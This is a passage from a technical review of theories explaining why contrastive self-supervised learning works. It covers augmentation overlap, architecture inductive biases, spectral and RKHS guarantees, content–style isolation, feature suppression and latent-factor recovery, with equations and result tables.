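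This is a serious problem for the spectral guarantee if one applies it to those images. Saunshi and colleagues prove that if a classifier can identify the source with an error rate of q, then the eigenvalue that measures how well the graph holds together is at most

$$\lambda_{m+1}\le\frac{2q}{1-m/N}$$

for N images and m dimensions. With q = 0.005, m = 128 and N = 5,000, the eigenvalue is at most 0.01. One form of the guarantee divides α by this eigenvalue. To promise an error below 10%, ignoring constants, α would have to be below 0.001, so at most one view in a thousand could be too ambiguous to classify. The guarantee also divides any excess in the contrastive loss by the square of a number no larger than 0.01. An encoder just 0.0001 above the minimum loss would then have no guarantee at all.

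HaoChen and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They say a graph built from a training set would be "nearly empty", and that only the graph of all possible photographs matters. Photographs of two very different French bulldogs may share no view, but a series of photographs of other bulldogs could link them, even if nobody ever took those photographs. The identification test can't rule this out, because a view that identifies one of 5,000 photographs may still match some photograph outside the dataset.

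However, this reply requires the network to extrapolate sensibly to the missing bulldogs, since it trains only on the photographs in the dataset. HaoChen and colleagues acknowledge that their result for finite datasets relies on this extrapolation. They assume that the network can represent the right eigenvectors and that its complexity is limited, and they note that an argument from the training graph alone would need exponentially many images.

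Zhang and colleagues cannot use the same reply, because they define their graph on the dataset itself. They could answer that a link needs only one shared view, and that 0.5% of an image's views is still many. But a 200-epoch run draws about 400 views of each image. Only two of these would be ambiguous, and some of those may be the classifier's mistakes. Such a small number of shared views would have little effect on training.

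### Whether similar views are enough

A more promising reply is that views don't have to be identical. Two close-ups of tyres from different cars differ in a few pixels, but the network may still give them nearly the same features. If those features are a distance δ apart, any view of one car is within 2ε + δ of any view of the other. Chains then work almost as before, and the links to count are the ones Zhang and colleagues drew on CIFAR-10.

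This version is more plausible than exact overlap, but it changes what the theory explains, because the distance δ depends on the encoder and not just on the augmentations. The identification networks could tell such views apart, so an encoder could also place them far apart. Doing so even lowers the contrastive loss, because the two close-ups come from different images and serve as negatives for each other. The car images cluster only if the network tends to give similar inputs similar features even though the loss pushes them apart.

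Experiments with added pixels support the same conclusion. Saunshi and colleagues marked every image with its own pixels, so the augmentations of different images never overlapped exactly. A ResNet still learned useful features from these images, but a vision transformer did not, which means that it is not enough for images to look alike to a person.

The 2025 tests do not measure how much photographs overlap exactly. Zhang and colleagues measured closeness in a trained encoder's features, so their measure reflects the network as well as the photographs. Cheng and colleagues confirmed their predictions on artificial data with plenty of overlap built in, since each of the three types of view turned into each of the others with a probability of 0.2 or 0.3.

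A guarantee based on similar views must specify which views a given network will represent similarly. *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* does this by counting a group of views as connected if the network cannot split it, even if parts of the group are not linked in the augmentation graph.

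## What the network architecture and training method contribute

A less flexible network can learn better features than a more flexible one, even though its contrastive loss is higher. This happens when the less flexible network can't represent the bad arrangements of features that the other might learn. Saunshi and colleagues built a small example in which the reasons can be calculated.

### The hypercube example

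Each input is a list of 50 numbers, all either 1 or −1. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the first ten numbers. An augmentation leaves those ten unchanged and multiplies the other 40 by random factors between 0 and 1. The first ten are like the object in a photograph, and the other 40 are like its lighting and colour.

Shrinking a number doesn't change its sign, so no two inputs share a view. By Lemma 4.1, useless encoders with a low loss must then exist. For example, if any encoder that uses only the first ten numbers is given the signs of ten of the other 40 instead, its loss doesn't change, but its features become unrelated to the label.

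The table compares three trained encoders with two that reach the lowest possible loss. The trained encoders had 20 outputs, and their figures are averages over ten runs.

| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal and useful | 4.939 | 100% |
| Optimal and useless | 4.939 | 50% |
| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Two-layer network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear encoder | 5.134 | 99.5% |

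The linear encoder has the worst loss and the best accuracy of the trained encoders. It can't compute a sign, so if it uses one of the last 40 numbers, its output changes whenever the random factor does. The average square of a shrunken number is 1/3, and the average product of its values in two views is 1/4, so a quarter of the variation is disagreement between views. The first ten numbers cause no disagreement, so a linear encoder gets a lower loss by using them.

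But the features are less uniform, because ten input numbers can fill only ten of the 20 output dimensions. The losses in the table fit this explanation closely. With 1,022 negatives and a temperature of 0.5, the setting in Saunshi and colleagues' image experiments, an encoder that copies the first ten numbers and normalises them would have a loss of 5.134. Perfectly aligned features spread evenly over all 20 dimensions would have a loss of about 5.036, close to the two-layer network's 5.039.

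The two-layer network can approximate the sign of a number, so it can make the last 40 numbers nearly as stable as the first ten. The loss then differs little whether the network encodes the numbers that matter or the others.

Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, raised accuracy by 15 points and left the loss almost unchanged. A likely reason is that approximating a sign function well requires a steep slope, and therefore large weights. The gain may be overstated, because Saunshi and colleagues chose the strength of the weight decay based on accuracy on the labelled task.

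They also prove a guarantee for linear encoders trained with the spectral loss. If the label is the first coordinate, the classification error is at most 32k times the amount by which the loss exceeds the best linear encoder's, where k is the number of coordinates that augmentation does not change. With k = 10, a linear encoder within 0.0001 of the best loss has an error of at most 3.2%. No such guarantee is possible for unrestricted encoders in this setting.

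### Identifying pixels and news articles

The CIFAR-10 test with identifying pixels applies the same idea to photographs. Saunshi and colleagues computed a 128-bit code from each image and wrote it into 16 pixels of every view, after the cropping and colour changes. A network can then match views perfectly from the code alone. The vision transformer and the MLP-Mixer failed the test, but ResNet-18 classified about as well as it did without the code.

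ResNet-18 may have ignored the code because of its design, though Saunshi and colleagues don't test this. A ResNet applies the same filters everywhere and averages the results over the image, so it has difficulty reading 16 scattered pixels whose meaning depends on their exact positions. The other two networks process an image as a grid of patches and can treat each position differently.

With SimCLR's full set of augmentations and no code, the three architectures behaved similarly. The differences between them grew when Saunshi and colleagues removed random cropping, and then horizontal flips. Architecture seems to matter most when the augmentations leave easy shortcuts.

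Saunshi and colleagues tried four ways of making views of the news articles from the AG News dataset. The model that averages word vectors did well with all four. They also tested the transformer and a GRU, an older design that processes one word at a time. When views were made by randomly deleting words, the GRU worked but the transformer did not. Shuffling the remaining words helped the transformer but did not close the gap. When each view was either the first or the second half of an article, both the GRU and the transformer failed.

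Both recovered when the whole article was added as a third possible view. Augmentation overlap can't easily explain this, because adding the whole article makes two articles less likely to share a view.

### A loss for Gaussian features

Torralba and Weiss work out what a simple convolutional network should learn from images. They first replace the contrastive loss with one that depends only on averages and covariances. Earlier, the crowding term appeared as a cross-entropy between the features and a blurred copy of themselves, with its sign reversed. For Gaussian features, that quantity has an exact formula. With unlimited negatives, the contrastive loss then equals, up to a constant,

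$$\frac{1}{2\tau}\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert^2-\frac12\log\det(\Sigma+\tau I)-\frac12\operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\right)$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the features and I is the identity matrix. Torralba and Weiss fix the total variance at one instead of giving every vector length one. The last two terms fall as the variance in any direction grows, but each addition lowers them less than the one before. With the total fixed, these terms are therefore lowest when every direction has the same variance. Giving every direction the same variance is called whitening.

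Alignment complicates this, because some directions are less stable under augmentation than others. Suppose the earlier layers are fixed and only a final linear layer is trained. For each direction k of variation in the fixed features, let λₖ be the average squared difference along k between two views of an image, divided by the variance along k across images. λₖ is 0 if the augmentations change nothing along k, and 2 if two views of one image differ as much as two unrelated images.

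If direction k already has variance Pₖ, giving it slightly more changes the loss in proportion to

$$\lambda_k-\frac{\tau}{P_k+\tau}-\left(\frac{\tau}{P_k+\tau}\right)^2$$

The best solution assigns the total variance in small steps, each to the direction where this quantity is lowest. Engineers call this method water-filling and use it to divide power among communication channels. With τ = 0.5 and three directions whose λ values are 0.1, 0.5 and 1.8, the first gets 69% of the variance, the second 31% and the third none. Unused dimensions can therefore be part of the best solution and don't necessarily mean that training failed.

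### Why the filters become sinusoids

Any image is a sum of gratings, which are regular patterns of light and dark stripes. Gratings differ in the direction of their stripes and in their spatial frequency, which is higher for finer stripes. The image's power at a grating's frequency is the square of that grating's strength.

Torralba and Weiss assume that the statistics of a dataset are the same everywhere in the picture. For large images, the strengths of different gratings are then approximately Gaussian and independent of each other. They found that this held approximately on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. In natural images, the average power of a grating also falls as its stripes get finer.

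Their network slides each filter over the image, squares the response at every position, averages over the whole image, and combines the averages in a linear layer. Averaging the squares discards the position of every pattern. What remains for each filter is a weighted sum of the image's powers:

$$\sum_k |h_k|^2\,|x_k|^2$$

where xₖ and hₖ are the strengths of grating k in the image and in the filter. Whatever filters it learns, this network can only measure powers, so the architecture has settled much of the outcome before training starts.

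The power at each frequency varies independently, and the augmentations in the theory act on each frequency separately, so water-filling assigns variance one frequency at a time. A filter that responds to a single frequency is a sinusoid, so sinusoidal filters achieve the lowest loss. The linear layer then amplifies the weaker of the chosen frequencies until all of them vary by similar amounts. Torralba and Weiss call this partial whitening because the network ignores the remaining frequencies.

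Sinusoids aren't the only optimal filters, because the linear layer can sometimes undo a mixture of frequencies. They become the only optimal filters if there are as many filters as outputs and the linear layer is frozen at a random rotation.

### Easy augmentations leave the choice open

Torralba and Weiss first consider three easy augmentations. One shifts the image so that whatever leaves at one edge comes back at the opposite edge, another changes brightness and contrast, and the third blurs the image by deleting all frequencies above a cutoff. Shifting an image does not change its powers. The following features, scaled to length one, are therefore perfectly aligned, and they are also white:

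$$f_i(x)=\frac{|x_{k_i}|^2}{g_{k_i}}$$

Here g is the average power at the chosen frequency. These features minimise the Gaussian loss for any set of frequencies below the cutoff, excluding frequency zero, which is the average brightness. An encoder that measures the 32 coarsest gratings therefore has exactly the same loss as one that measures the 32 finest gratings that survive the blur. There is no reason to expect an arbitrary choice of frequencies to help with recognising objects, so a restricted architecture is not enough by itself.

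Harder augmentations break the tie. Torralba and Weiss add random noise to the shifted image, which resembles the effect of real cropping, where new content enters at the edges. For noise of variance σ²,

$$\lambda_k=c_1\frac{\sigma^2}{g_k}+c_2\frac{\sigma^4}{g_k^2}$$

with positive constants c₁ and c₂. Noise disturbs weak frequencies most, so water-filling drops the finest gratings. Among those it keeps, whitening amplifies the weakest most. The network ends up most sensitive to middle frequencies, which are strong enough to survive the noise and weak enough to need amplifying. A change of contrast can't break the tie, because it gives every frequency the same λ.

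These theorems concern the Gaussian loss, and the optimal features don't quite fit its assumption because the squared strength of a Gaussian grating follows a skewed, exponential distribution. The theorems therefore don't prove that the same features minimise InfoNCE. But a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 reached nearly identical accuracy with either loss, and the simple network also learned sinusoids when trained with InfoNCE.

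### What the trained networks learned

Torralba and Weiss trained simple networks with 256 filters and 32 outputs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and six sets of artificial images. The artificial sets contained fractal noise or "dead leaves" (piles of random overlapping shapes). With shifted crops as the augmentation, the filters became sinusoids on every dataset. Replacing the squares with the more common ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, made little difference. Filters trained on colour images responded to grey, red–green or blue–yellow gratings, as the theory predicts.

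The filters were sinusoids even for centred face photographs, whose statistics depend on position. Torralba and Weiss attribute this to the averaging step, which prevents the network from using position.

Training improved nearest-neighbour accuracy on CIFAR-10 considerably over random filters, but most of the gain came from partial whitening, which needs no contrastive learning. Projecting each image onto its 32 main directions of variation and rescaling them gave 47% accuracy, and the trained networks did about as well for most augmentations.

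The exception was the set of augmentations people use in practice, which are horizontal flips, crops of random size and shape, and nonlinear colour changes. These produced filters that respond to small local patterns, and accuracy rose beyond what whitening could explain. The theory therefore explains least about the augmentations that work best. Torralba and Weiss list the simple networks and augmentations as the main limitation of their work.

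The theory helps explain why contrastive training on pictures of noise gives useful features for real photographs, as Torralba, Wang, Isola and others found in 2021. If the network mainly learns which frequencies to measure, noise with the right power at each frequency should be enough. Consistent with this, the artificial images were most useful when their power spectrum was close to that of CIFAR-10.

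The length of training also affected the features. With shifted crops, the filters moved to higher frequencies as training continued. The loss kept falling, but accuracy peaked around epoch 100 and then declined, so the loss did not indicate when to stop training.

### Guarantees that include the architecture

*A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, by HaoChen and Ma, extends the hypercube argument to networks in general. It divides all views into groups and asks whether the network can split a group further. For every group S and every function g that the network can compute, including a linear readout of its features, it requires that

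$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(g(x)-g(y))^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(g(x)-g(x'))^2\right]}\ge\beta$$

where x and y are a positive pair inside S, and x and x′ are independent views from S. Suppose a group contains bulldogs and poodles with no links between them. An unrestricted function could output 0 for every bulldog and 1 for every poodle, which makes the ratio zero. If the network can't compute such a function, the dogs still count as one group.

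For groups of equal size P, HaoChen and Ma prove that the squared error of the best linear classifier is at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\cdot\frac{P}{P-\alpha}$$

where α is the probability that a positive pair crosses between groups. With ten groups, α = 0.001 and β = 0.1, this is about 0.01. The theorem assumes that every item in a group has the same label, that the network can output exactly 1 for one group and 0 for the others, and that training finds the network's lowest loss. The number of outputs must also equal the number of groups, because extra outputs could fill up with the wrong features. The loss is a relative of the spectral loss rather than InfoNCE.

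A more general version covers groups arranged in a pattern, such as the corners of a cube. In the hypercube example with a single coordinate as the label, this version guarantees that a linear encoder with ten outputs makes no errors. If the encoder can be any function, some encoders that minimise the loss do no better than always predicting zero, even with 2⁴⁹ (about 560 trillion) outputs.

Another example in the paper shows why convolution helps. A short pattern of s numbers determines the label, but it can appear anywhere in an input of length d. A convolutional network needs 2ˢ outputs, one per pattern, because it checks for each pattern at every position. A fully connected network of the same depth can fail with fewer than d × 2ˢ⁻¹ outputs. With d = 50 and s = 10, the convolutional network needs 1,024 outputs, while the fully connected one can fail with up to 25,599.

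HaoChen and Ma tested their assumptions by measuring how well real networks can divide CIFAR-10 into m parts. A score near zero means the network found m nearly separate parts.

| Number of parts (m) | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 | Wide ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.131 | 0.053 | 0.080 | 0.072 |
| 30 | 0.166 | 0.090 | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| 100 | 0.224 | 0.163 | 0.138 | 0.168 |
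| 300 | 0.521 | 0.459 | 0.340 | 0.389 |

They take the rise from top to bottom as support for the idea that networks can form only a few separate groups. The rise alone is weak evidence, because the score averages over the m most stable features available, and that average can't improve as m grows. The size of the scores at m = 300 is stronger evidence. The 5,000-image test suggests that CIFAR-10 images share almost no views, so an unrestricted function could divide them into 300 parts with a score close to zero, but these networks' scores were far from zero. However, the scores come from trained networks, so they don't show whether the architectures can't represent such a division or gradient descent failed to find one.

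### A guarantee without the architecture

Zhai, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Augmentation-based Self-Supervised Representation Learning via RKHS Approximation and Regression*, prove a guarantee that holds for an encoder of any architecture and size. Their main assumption is that the quantity to be predicted is the average, over an item's views, of some function that changes little between those views. A small number ε limits the change.

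The strength of the augmentations enters through a quantity κ, the augmentation complexity:

$$\kappa^2=\max_x\int\frac{p(a\mid x)^2}{p(a)}\,da$$

Here p(a | x) is the probability that item x produces view a, and p(a) is the overall probability of that view. For N equally likely items, κ² is 1 if they all produce the same views and N if they share none.

Leaving out constants and noise in the labels, and scaling the target so that its mean square is at most 1, the squared error of a linear predictor is at most

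$$\frac{\theta^2(\theta+\varepsilon)}{(1-\theta^2)(1-\varepsilon)}+\frac{\kappa}{1-\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{S}{n}}$$

where n is the number of labelled examples and S is at most one more than the number of features. The trace gap θ measures how far the encoder falls short of the best features that the augmentations define, which are leading eigenfunctions like those in the spectral guarantee. The bound requires θ to be below 1.

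The formula contains no measure of the network's complexity, but the architecture can still affect θ. Zhai and colleagues prove that θ approaches its lowest possible value as the amount of unlabelled data grows, but only for an encoder that computes exactly the best features for its training data. Whether a ResNet trained by gradient descent comes close to those features depends on the network and its training.

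Making the bound small also takes a lot of labelled data. If the inputs are corners of a 50-dimensional cube and each view hides a random half of the coordinates, κ² is 1.5⁵⁰, or about 640 million. Bringing the second term below 0.1 would take at least 64 billion labelled examples, ignoring constants. Hiding one continuous block lowers κ² to at most 34 million, so the kind of masking matters as well as the amount. Zhai and colleagues name this exponential growth as their main limitation, but suggest that it may not occur with real data, which may vary in far fewer dimensions.

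The experiments used language models trained to fill in hidden words, which is not contrastive learning. Hiding more words lowered the estimated κ, but accuracy peaked at intermediate amounts, with 15% of words hidden for a question-answering task and 40% for classifying film reviews.

### Where the two sides disagree

Saunshi and colleagues prove that if items share no views (disjoint augmentations), no guarantee based only on the augmentations and the loss can be useful. Zhai and colleagues prove a guarantee that needs nothing beyond good enough augmentations. They point out that the two results are compatible, calling disjoint augmentations "a poor choice of augmentation" and agreeing that a suitable architecture can still make them work. They also expect the architecture to help in ordinary cases, partly because their theorem averages an item's features over all its views, while people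 usually apply the network directly to the unaltered item.

Saunshi and colleagues described the 2021 spectral guarantee as independent of the network, but Zhai and colleagues confirmed with its authors that the theorem depends on the network's complexity.

The remaining disagreement is about which case real photographs resemble. The 5,000-image test used SimCLR's standard augmentations, and the networks' accuracy implies that κ² for those images is at least 4,950, where the worst possible value is 5,000. With 128 features, θ² would be at least 0.989 and the first term of the bound would exceed 80, while always predicting zero gives an error of at most 1. By this standard, these augmentations are a poor choice, even though they made contrastive learning successful.

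Zhai and colleagues could reply, as HaoChen and colleagues did, that the distribution of all possible photographs matters, not 5,000 of them. Nobody has measured κ for that distribution, and Zhai and colleagues doubt that it would be favourable. They write that the kinds of overlap other theories assume within a class are hard to justify in any practical setting.

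## Which properties of the data the features keep and which they lose

Two theories of what contrastive features contain make opposite assumptions about the augmentations. The theory of content and style predicts that features keep whatever the augmentations never change and lose the rest. The theory of latent recovery predicts that features keep all the latent factors, the variables that determine each image, such as an object's identity, position and lighting. But it assumes that the augmentations change every one of those factors.

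### Content and style

*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) divides the latent factors into content c, which is the same in both views of a positive pair, and style s, which can differ. An unknown function g turns the factors into an image, so a positive pair consists of x = g(c, s) and y = g(c, s′). The choice of augmentations determines which factors count as content. If the augmentations change only colours, for example, then shape and position are content and colour is style.

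The theorem concerns an encoder whose outputs lie in a cube with one dimension for each content factor. The encoder minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert^2-H(f(x))$$

where H is the entropy of the features. This objective combines alignment with an even spread, as the contrastive loss does approximately when there are many negatives. Under the theorem's assumptions, any smooth encoder that minimises it satisfies f(x) = h(c) for some reversible function h. The features then determine the content completely and depend on nothing else.

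The proof first shows that an ideal encoder exists. The content factors can always be transformed to fill the cube evenly, and an encoder that outputs the transformed content has zero alignment loss and the highest possible entropy. Every other minimiser must therefore have the same alignment loss and entropy. If a minimiser's output depended on style, two views with different styles would sometimes get different features, and its alignment loss would be above zero. So the output depends on content alone. A smooth function that spreads the content evenly over a cube of the same dimension must also be reversible, so it loses no content.

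Photographs meet the assumptions only roughly. The image must determine every latent factor, but it doesn't when one object hides another. The content must be identical in both views, but a crop can leave out the object. The encoder must have exactly as many outputs as there are content factors. In tests on artificial data, encoders with fewer outputs kept a mixture of the content factors, and encoders with more outputs used the extra outputs to encode style, which raised the entropy.

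The theorem also doesn't determine how the features are arranged, because h can be any reversible function. Suppose the content is a point in a square, and the task is to tell the left half from the right. An encoder that copies the point lets a linear classifier score 100%. A second encoder also swirls the largest disc that fits in the square, turning each point about the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre. The swirl is smooth and reversible and preserves areas, so alignment and entropy stay the same. But if the swirl is strong enough, the best linear classifier scores only about 61%. The theory of content and style therefore covers which information the features contain, but not whether a linear probe can use it.

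Features that lose style can sometimes still be used to predict it. With five content factors and five independent style factors, von Kügelgen and colleagues could predict content from the features with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 1.00, and style with an R² of only 0.07. When the style factors depended on the content and on each other, the figures were 0.99 and 0.80, probably because content then predicts much of the style. For example, if most tractors in a dataset are red, features that record only shape still reveal a lot about colour.

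### Tasks that need a lost property

Rotation gives a simple way to measure the harm from losing a property. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, trained encoders on ImageNet-100 with MoCo, with and without random quarter turns among the augmentations. They then trained linear classifiers on the frozen features, one to predict which of four orientations an image had and one to identify the object.

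| Training | Which way up | Object class |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo without rotation | 61.1% | 81.0% |
| MoCo with rotation | 43.3% | 79.4% |
| Separate output for rotation (LooC) | 65.2% | 80.2% |
| Supervised | 72.3% | 83.7% |

Adding rotation lowered accuracy by 17.8 points on the task that required information about rotation. Accuracy was still well above the 25% expected from guessing, so the features kept some of that information. This may be because the classifiers used a layer before the projection head, which the loss affects only indirectly.

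The third row shows leave-one-out contrastive learning (LooC), the remedy that Xiao and colleagues propose. The network has one output that is invariant to all augmentations and another for each augmentation it should stay sensitive to. In the rotation output, a positive pair is two views turned by the same angle but with different colours. Views of the same image at other angles count as negatives. The layers that all the outputs share must therefore keep information about the angle.

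Colour matters more for telling species apart than for recognising common objects. In a model trained with colour, rotation and texture changes, one output kept information about colour and another was unaffected by all three changes. Adding the first output to the second raised accuracy from 38.5% to 42.9% on iNaturalist, a collection of 1,010 species, but only from 78.5% to 79.7% on ImageNet-100.

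Part of these gains comes from giving the classifier more features. When Xiao and colleagues gave ordinary MoCo several outputs without training any of them to retain information about an augmentation, its iNaturalist accuracy rose from 39.5% to 43.4%. Training the outputs to retain information about colour, rotation and texture raised it further, to 45.9%, so about 2.5 points of the gain came from that information.

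Keeping a property can also make classification worse. On photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage, adding the output that retains information about texture lowered accuracy from 48.0% to 44.1%, probably because the classifier relied on texture that the damage had altered. Adding the output that retains information about rotation raised accuracy to 52.6%.

### When one property suppresses the others

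According to the theory of content and style, an encoder keeps every property that the two views share. In practice, it often keeps only those that are easiest to learn, a failure called feature suppression.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues observed this on Causal3DIdent, a set of computer-generated images of seven kinds of object with known positions, rotations and colours. They trained a ResNet-18 with different augmentations and tried to predict the latent factors from its eight outputs. The table gives accuracy for the object's class, where guessing scores 0.14, and R² for the other factors.

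| Augmentations | Object class | Object position | Spotlight position | Object colour | Background colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

With small crops alone, the background colour was the only property in the table that the features kept. They lost the class, even though none of these augmentations changes it and the encoder should therefore always keep it. The crops must have shown enough of the object to identify its class, because classification was perfect with the same crops once colour distortion had made the background colour useless for matching views.

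Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that cropping and colour distortion together leave the class as the only content. The last row does not fully support this, because the features still predicted the spotlight's position with an R² of 0.93. Cropping moves the object within the picture but does not change which side is lit, which may be why the network could still use the spotlight to match views.

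Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, built three datasets to study suppression under controlled conditions:

- In DigitOnImageNet, they copied a handwritten digit to nine fixed places on each ImageNet photograph before augmentation. Using more distinct digits makes the digit more useful for identifying the photograph.
- In MultiDigits, they placed two digits on one canvas. One was always 20 pixels wide, and the other ranged from 20 to 80.
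- In RandBit, they gave each image extra channels that spelled out a random number in binary. The number was the same at every pixel and in both views.

Experiments showed that a few bits of easily learned shared information can suppress other features and even prevent the network from learning them at all. When an image held several objects, the dominant object suppressed features of the smaller ones. The number of objects did not explain this, since SimCLR's accuracy on single digits fell only from 98.9% to 96.4% in a related test with up to 16 digits of equal size at random positions.

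A few bits shared by both views are enough to bring the loss close to zero. Suppose the features record only a random code that both views share, and the temperature is low enough that negatives with other codes hardly matter. With a 10-bit code, about 16 of SimCLR's 16,382 negatives share the anchor's code, and the loss is about 2.8, compared with 9.7 for random guessing. With 20 bits, only one anchor in 64 has a negative with the same code, and the loss is about 0.01. Also learning what the image shows could then reduce the loss only slightly.

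A ResNet nonetheless learned useful features in Saunshi and colleagues' test with identifying pixels. This may be because their code was in a few scattered pixels, while RandBit repeats its code at every position in its own channels, where even a small filter can detect it.

Robinson and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, proved that an encoder that suppresses a feature and one that distinguishes its values can both minimise the loss. For example, suppose both views share two independent, evenly distributed angles, the direction of the light and the direction an object faces. If the features lie on a circle, an encoder can copy either angle and ignore the other, and it will be perfectly aligned and uniform in both cases. The content theorem does not cover this example because it requires one output dimension for each content factor.

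Robinson and colleagues also found that making the matching task harder improved some features but suppressed others that the network had represented well. Their remedy, implicit feature modification, alters the feature vectors of positives and negatives during training so the network must use a wider range of properties to tell them apart. This reduced suppression and improved results on ordinary and medical images. Another remedy is to train the network to reconstruct its input as well, but according to *Learning the Unlearned* (2024), this takes too much computation for large models of images and captions such as CLIP.

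The usual remedy is to add an augmentation that destroys the easy property. Two crops of one photograph tend to have similar colours, so SimCLR distorts the colours to force the network to match the crops by other properties. This helps with object recognition, but it also makes the features lose colour information that identifies a species. Choosing augmentations therefore means deciding which shared properties matter, and the loss gives no basis for that decision.

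### Recovering the latent factors

Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, reach a stronger conclusion from different assumptions. They suppose that each image has a vector z of latent factors, evenly distributed over a hypersphere, and that an unknown function g turns z into the image without giving two vectors the same image. The partner's factors z′ follow a bell-shaped von Mises–Fisher distribution centred on z:

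$$p(z'\mid z)\propto e^{\kappa z^\top z'}$$

The larger κ is, the closer partners tend to be. All factors can change, and by similar amounts. If a sufficiently flexible encoder minimises the contrastive loss with unlimited negatives, then

$$f(g(z))=Az$$

where A is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Training therefore undoes the process that generated the images, although the network never observes the factors.

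The proof starts from the limit theorem of Wang and Isola. Define the distribution that the encoder assigns to the partner as

$$q(z'\mid z)=\frac{e^{f(x)^\top f(y)/\tau}}{C(z)}$$

where C(z) is the integral of the numerator over all possible z′. The crowding term averages the same exponential over random negatives. Because the factors are uniform, this average equals C(z) divided by the area of the sphere. The limiting loss is then the cross-entropy between p and q plus a constant, and it is lowest when p and q are equal.

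If 1/τ equals κ, equality means that f(x)ᵀf(y) = zᵀz′. A partner can lie anywhere on the sphere, so the encoder must preserve the dot product between every pair of points. Rotations and reflections are the only functions from the sphere to itself that do this. If κ and 1/τ differ, the theorem allows the encoder to rescale its outputs.

This result assumes that the factors behind the data are uniformly distributed, rather than making uniformity a goal for the features. The features end up uniform only because they are a rotation of the factors, and rotating a uniform distribution leaves it uniform. If some factor values were more common than others, the best similarity would depend on the ratio p(z′ | z)/p(z′), which a dot product generally can't match.

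The ideal encoder keeps partners only as close as their factors are, so it is not perfectly aligned. With ten factors and κ = 10, partners have an average cosine of 0.63, and so do their features. Bringing partners closer than that would distort the distances between factors. Perfect alignment would map every input to the same point, since any point can be the partner of any other.

Rotating the features doesn't affect a linear probe, because the probe can fit any direction. But each output may then mix several factors, so a single output may not be enough to tell an object's colour. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that some distance measures, such as the sum of absolute differences, remove this ambiguity when the factors lie in a box. Training then recovers each factor separately, except for its order, sign and scale. On outlines of pedestrians from video, switching from squared to absolute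 differences raised the average correlation between outputs and individual factors from 58.3% to 77.1%. Absolute differences suit video because only a few factors change much between nearby frames.

In tests with ten artificial factors and a random network as the generator, a linear map from the features explained 99.4% of the variance in the factors, compared with 99.7% for supervised training and 67.0% for the raw observations. The figure stayed between 98.1% and 99.9% when the distributions violated the assumptions. Recovery failed only when the factors were so concentrated that negatives lay closer to the anchor than partners did.

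Results on images were less robust. Zimmermann and colleagues generated 250,000 pictures of a teapot by varying ten known factors, each drawn uniformly from a fixed range. A supervised model explained 98.7% of the variance in these factors.

| Source of positive pairs | Where the features lie | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby factors | Box | 96.7% |
| Nearby factors | Hypersphere | 65.7% |
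| SimCLR's augmentations | Hypersphere | 45.5% |

The last row is closest to ordinary contrastive learning, and its encoder recovered less than half of the variance. Latent recovery is therefore at best a partial explanation of why such features are useful.

### Factors that change by different amounts

One unrealistic assumption is that all the factors in a positive pair change by similar amounts. A tight crop can move an object a long way, while blurring affects sharpness only moderately and neither changes the object's class. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *InfoNCE: Identifying the Gap Between Theory and Practice*, allow for this by giving each factor i its own concentration λᵢ:

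$$p(z'\mid z)\propto e^{-\sum_i\lambda_i(z'_i-z_i)^2}$$

A factor with a large λᵢ behaves like content and one with a small λᵢ like style, so this model covers everything between the two earlier theories. Rusak and colleagues also changed the loss. AnInfoNCE, their version, replaces the dot product with a weighted squared distance and learns one weight for each output. They prove that it recovers the factors up to rotations among factors with the same λ.

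Ordinary InfoNCE lost the more variable factors, which are those with lower λ. In a test with five artificial factors at λ = 5 and five at λ = 25, its features explained almost none of the variance in the λ = 5 group, while AnInfoNCE recovered both groups. In another test, handwritten digits were generated from ten factors with λ values spread between 5 and 50. AnInfoNCE's features explained 99.7% of the variance in these factors, and InfoNCE's explained 77.4%.

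The factors are unknown for real photographs, so Rusak and colleagues measured how accurately a linear classifier could detect whether each of five colour changes had been applied to an image, a task where guessing is right 50% of the time.

| Dataset | Loss | Object class | Detecting colour changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | InfoNCE | 90.9% | 57.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | AnInfoNCE | 88.4% | 80.5% |
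| ImageNet | InfoNCE | 68.2% | 74.4% |
| ImageNet | AnInfoNCE | 59.0% | 79.3% |

AnInfoNCE's features kept more information about style but were worse for classification. So on these datasets, recovering more of the latent factors does not explain why contrastive features are good at recognising objects.

Recovering the factors does not have to harm classification, however. Rusak and colleagues made positive pairs on Causal3DIdent by changing the factors directly and generating new images. With these pairs, nonlinear predictions of the factors had an R² of 0.94 for AnInfoNCE and 0.24 for InfoNCE, and both methods identified the class perfectly. With ordinary augmentations, AnInfoNCE still recovered more (an R² of 0.65 against 0.51), but its class accuracy fell to 84% while InfoNCE's stayed at 100%.

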